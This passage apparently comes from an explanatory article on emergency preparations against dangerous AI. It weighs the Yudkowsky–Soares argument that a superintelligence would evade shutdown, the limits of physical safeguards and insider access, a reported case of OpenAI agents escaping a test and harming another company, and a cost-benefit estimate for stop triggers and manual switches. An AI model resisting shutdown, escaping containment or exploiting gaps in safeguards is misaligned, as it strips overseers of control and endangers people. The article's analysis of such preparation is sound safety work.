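Some people think none of these preparations would matter against a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, argue that such a system would have many ways to avoid being switched off, according to The Spectator's review of their book. They conclude that people must stop before anyone builds one. Gruetzemacher says researchers have done so little work on managing such incidents because of the belief that they are unmanageable.

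The argument does not depend on knowing how the AI would win, just as a novice can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. Planners can protect only against weaknesses they know about, so a much more capable adversary needs to find just one they missed. They also cannot test their defences against such a system beforehand, because a failed test could itself be catastrophic. Visible preparations could also reassure people and make them more willing to build such an AI.

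Physical limits offer some protection even against an AI that anticipates the preparations. Intelligence does not let a system break every cipher or operate a disconnected machine from a distance. But these limits protect people only if engineers have applied them correctly everywhere that matters and no insider gives the AI access. A response would probably fail against a far superior AI that has already spread around the world, as the pessimists argue.

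Their argument is weaker if they mean that preparation is always useless. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and harmed another company, and people still stopped them. More capable systems could be far more dangerous and still be beatable, at least for a while. The value of preparation therefore depends on how many emergencies involve systems that are dangerous but still beatable.

In the earlier budget example, a sensitive trigger with a 30-minute check brought $24 billion a year in benefits and cost $13 billion in upkeep and false alarms. If half of all emergencies involved an unbeatable AI, the benefit would fall to $12 billion and the package would lose $1 billion a year. Someone who expects most emergencies to be hopeless should therefore spend much more on preventing them. That person could still favour a cheaper package, such as tested stop commands and manual switches, for emergencies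 where people can beat the AI.
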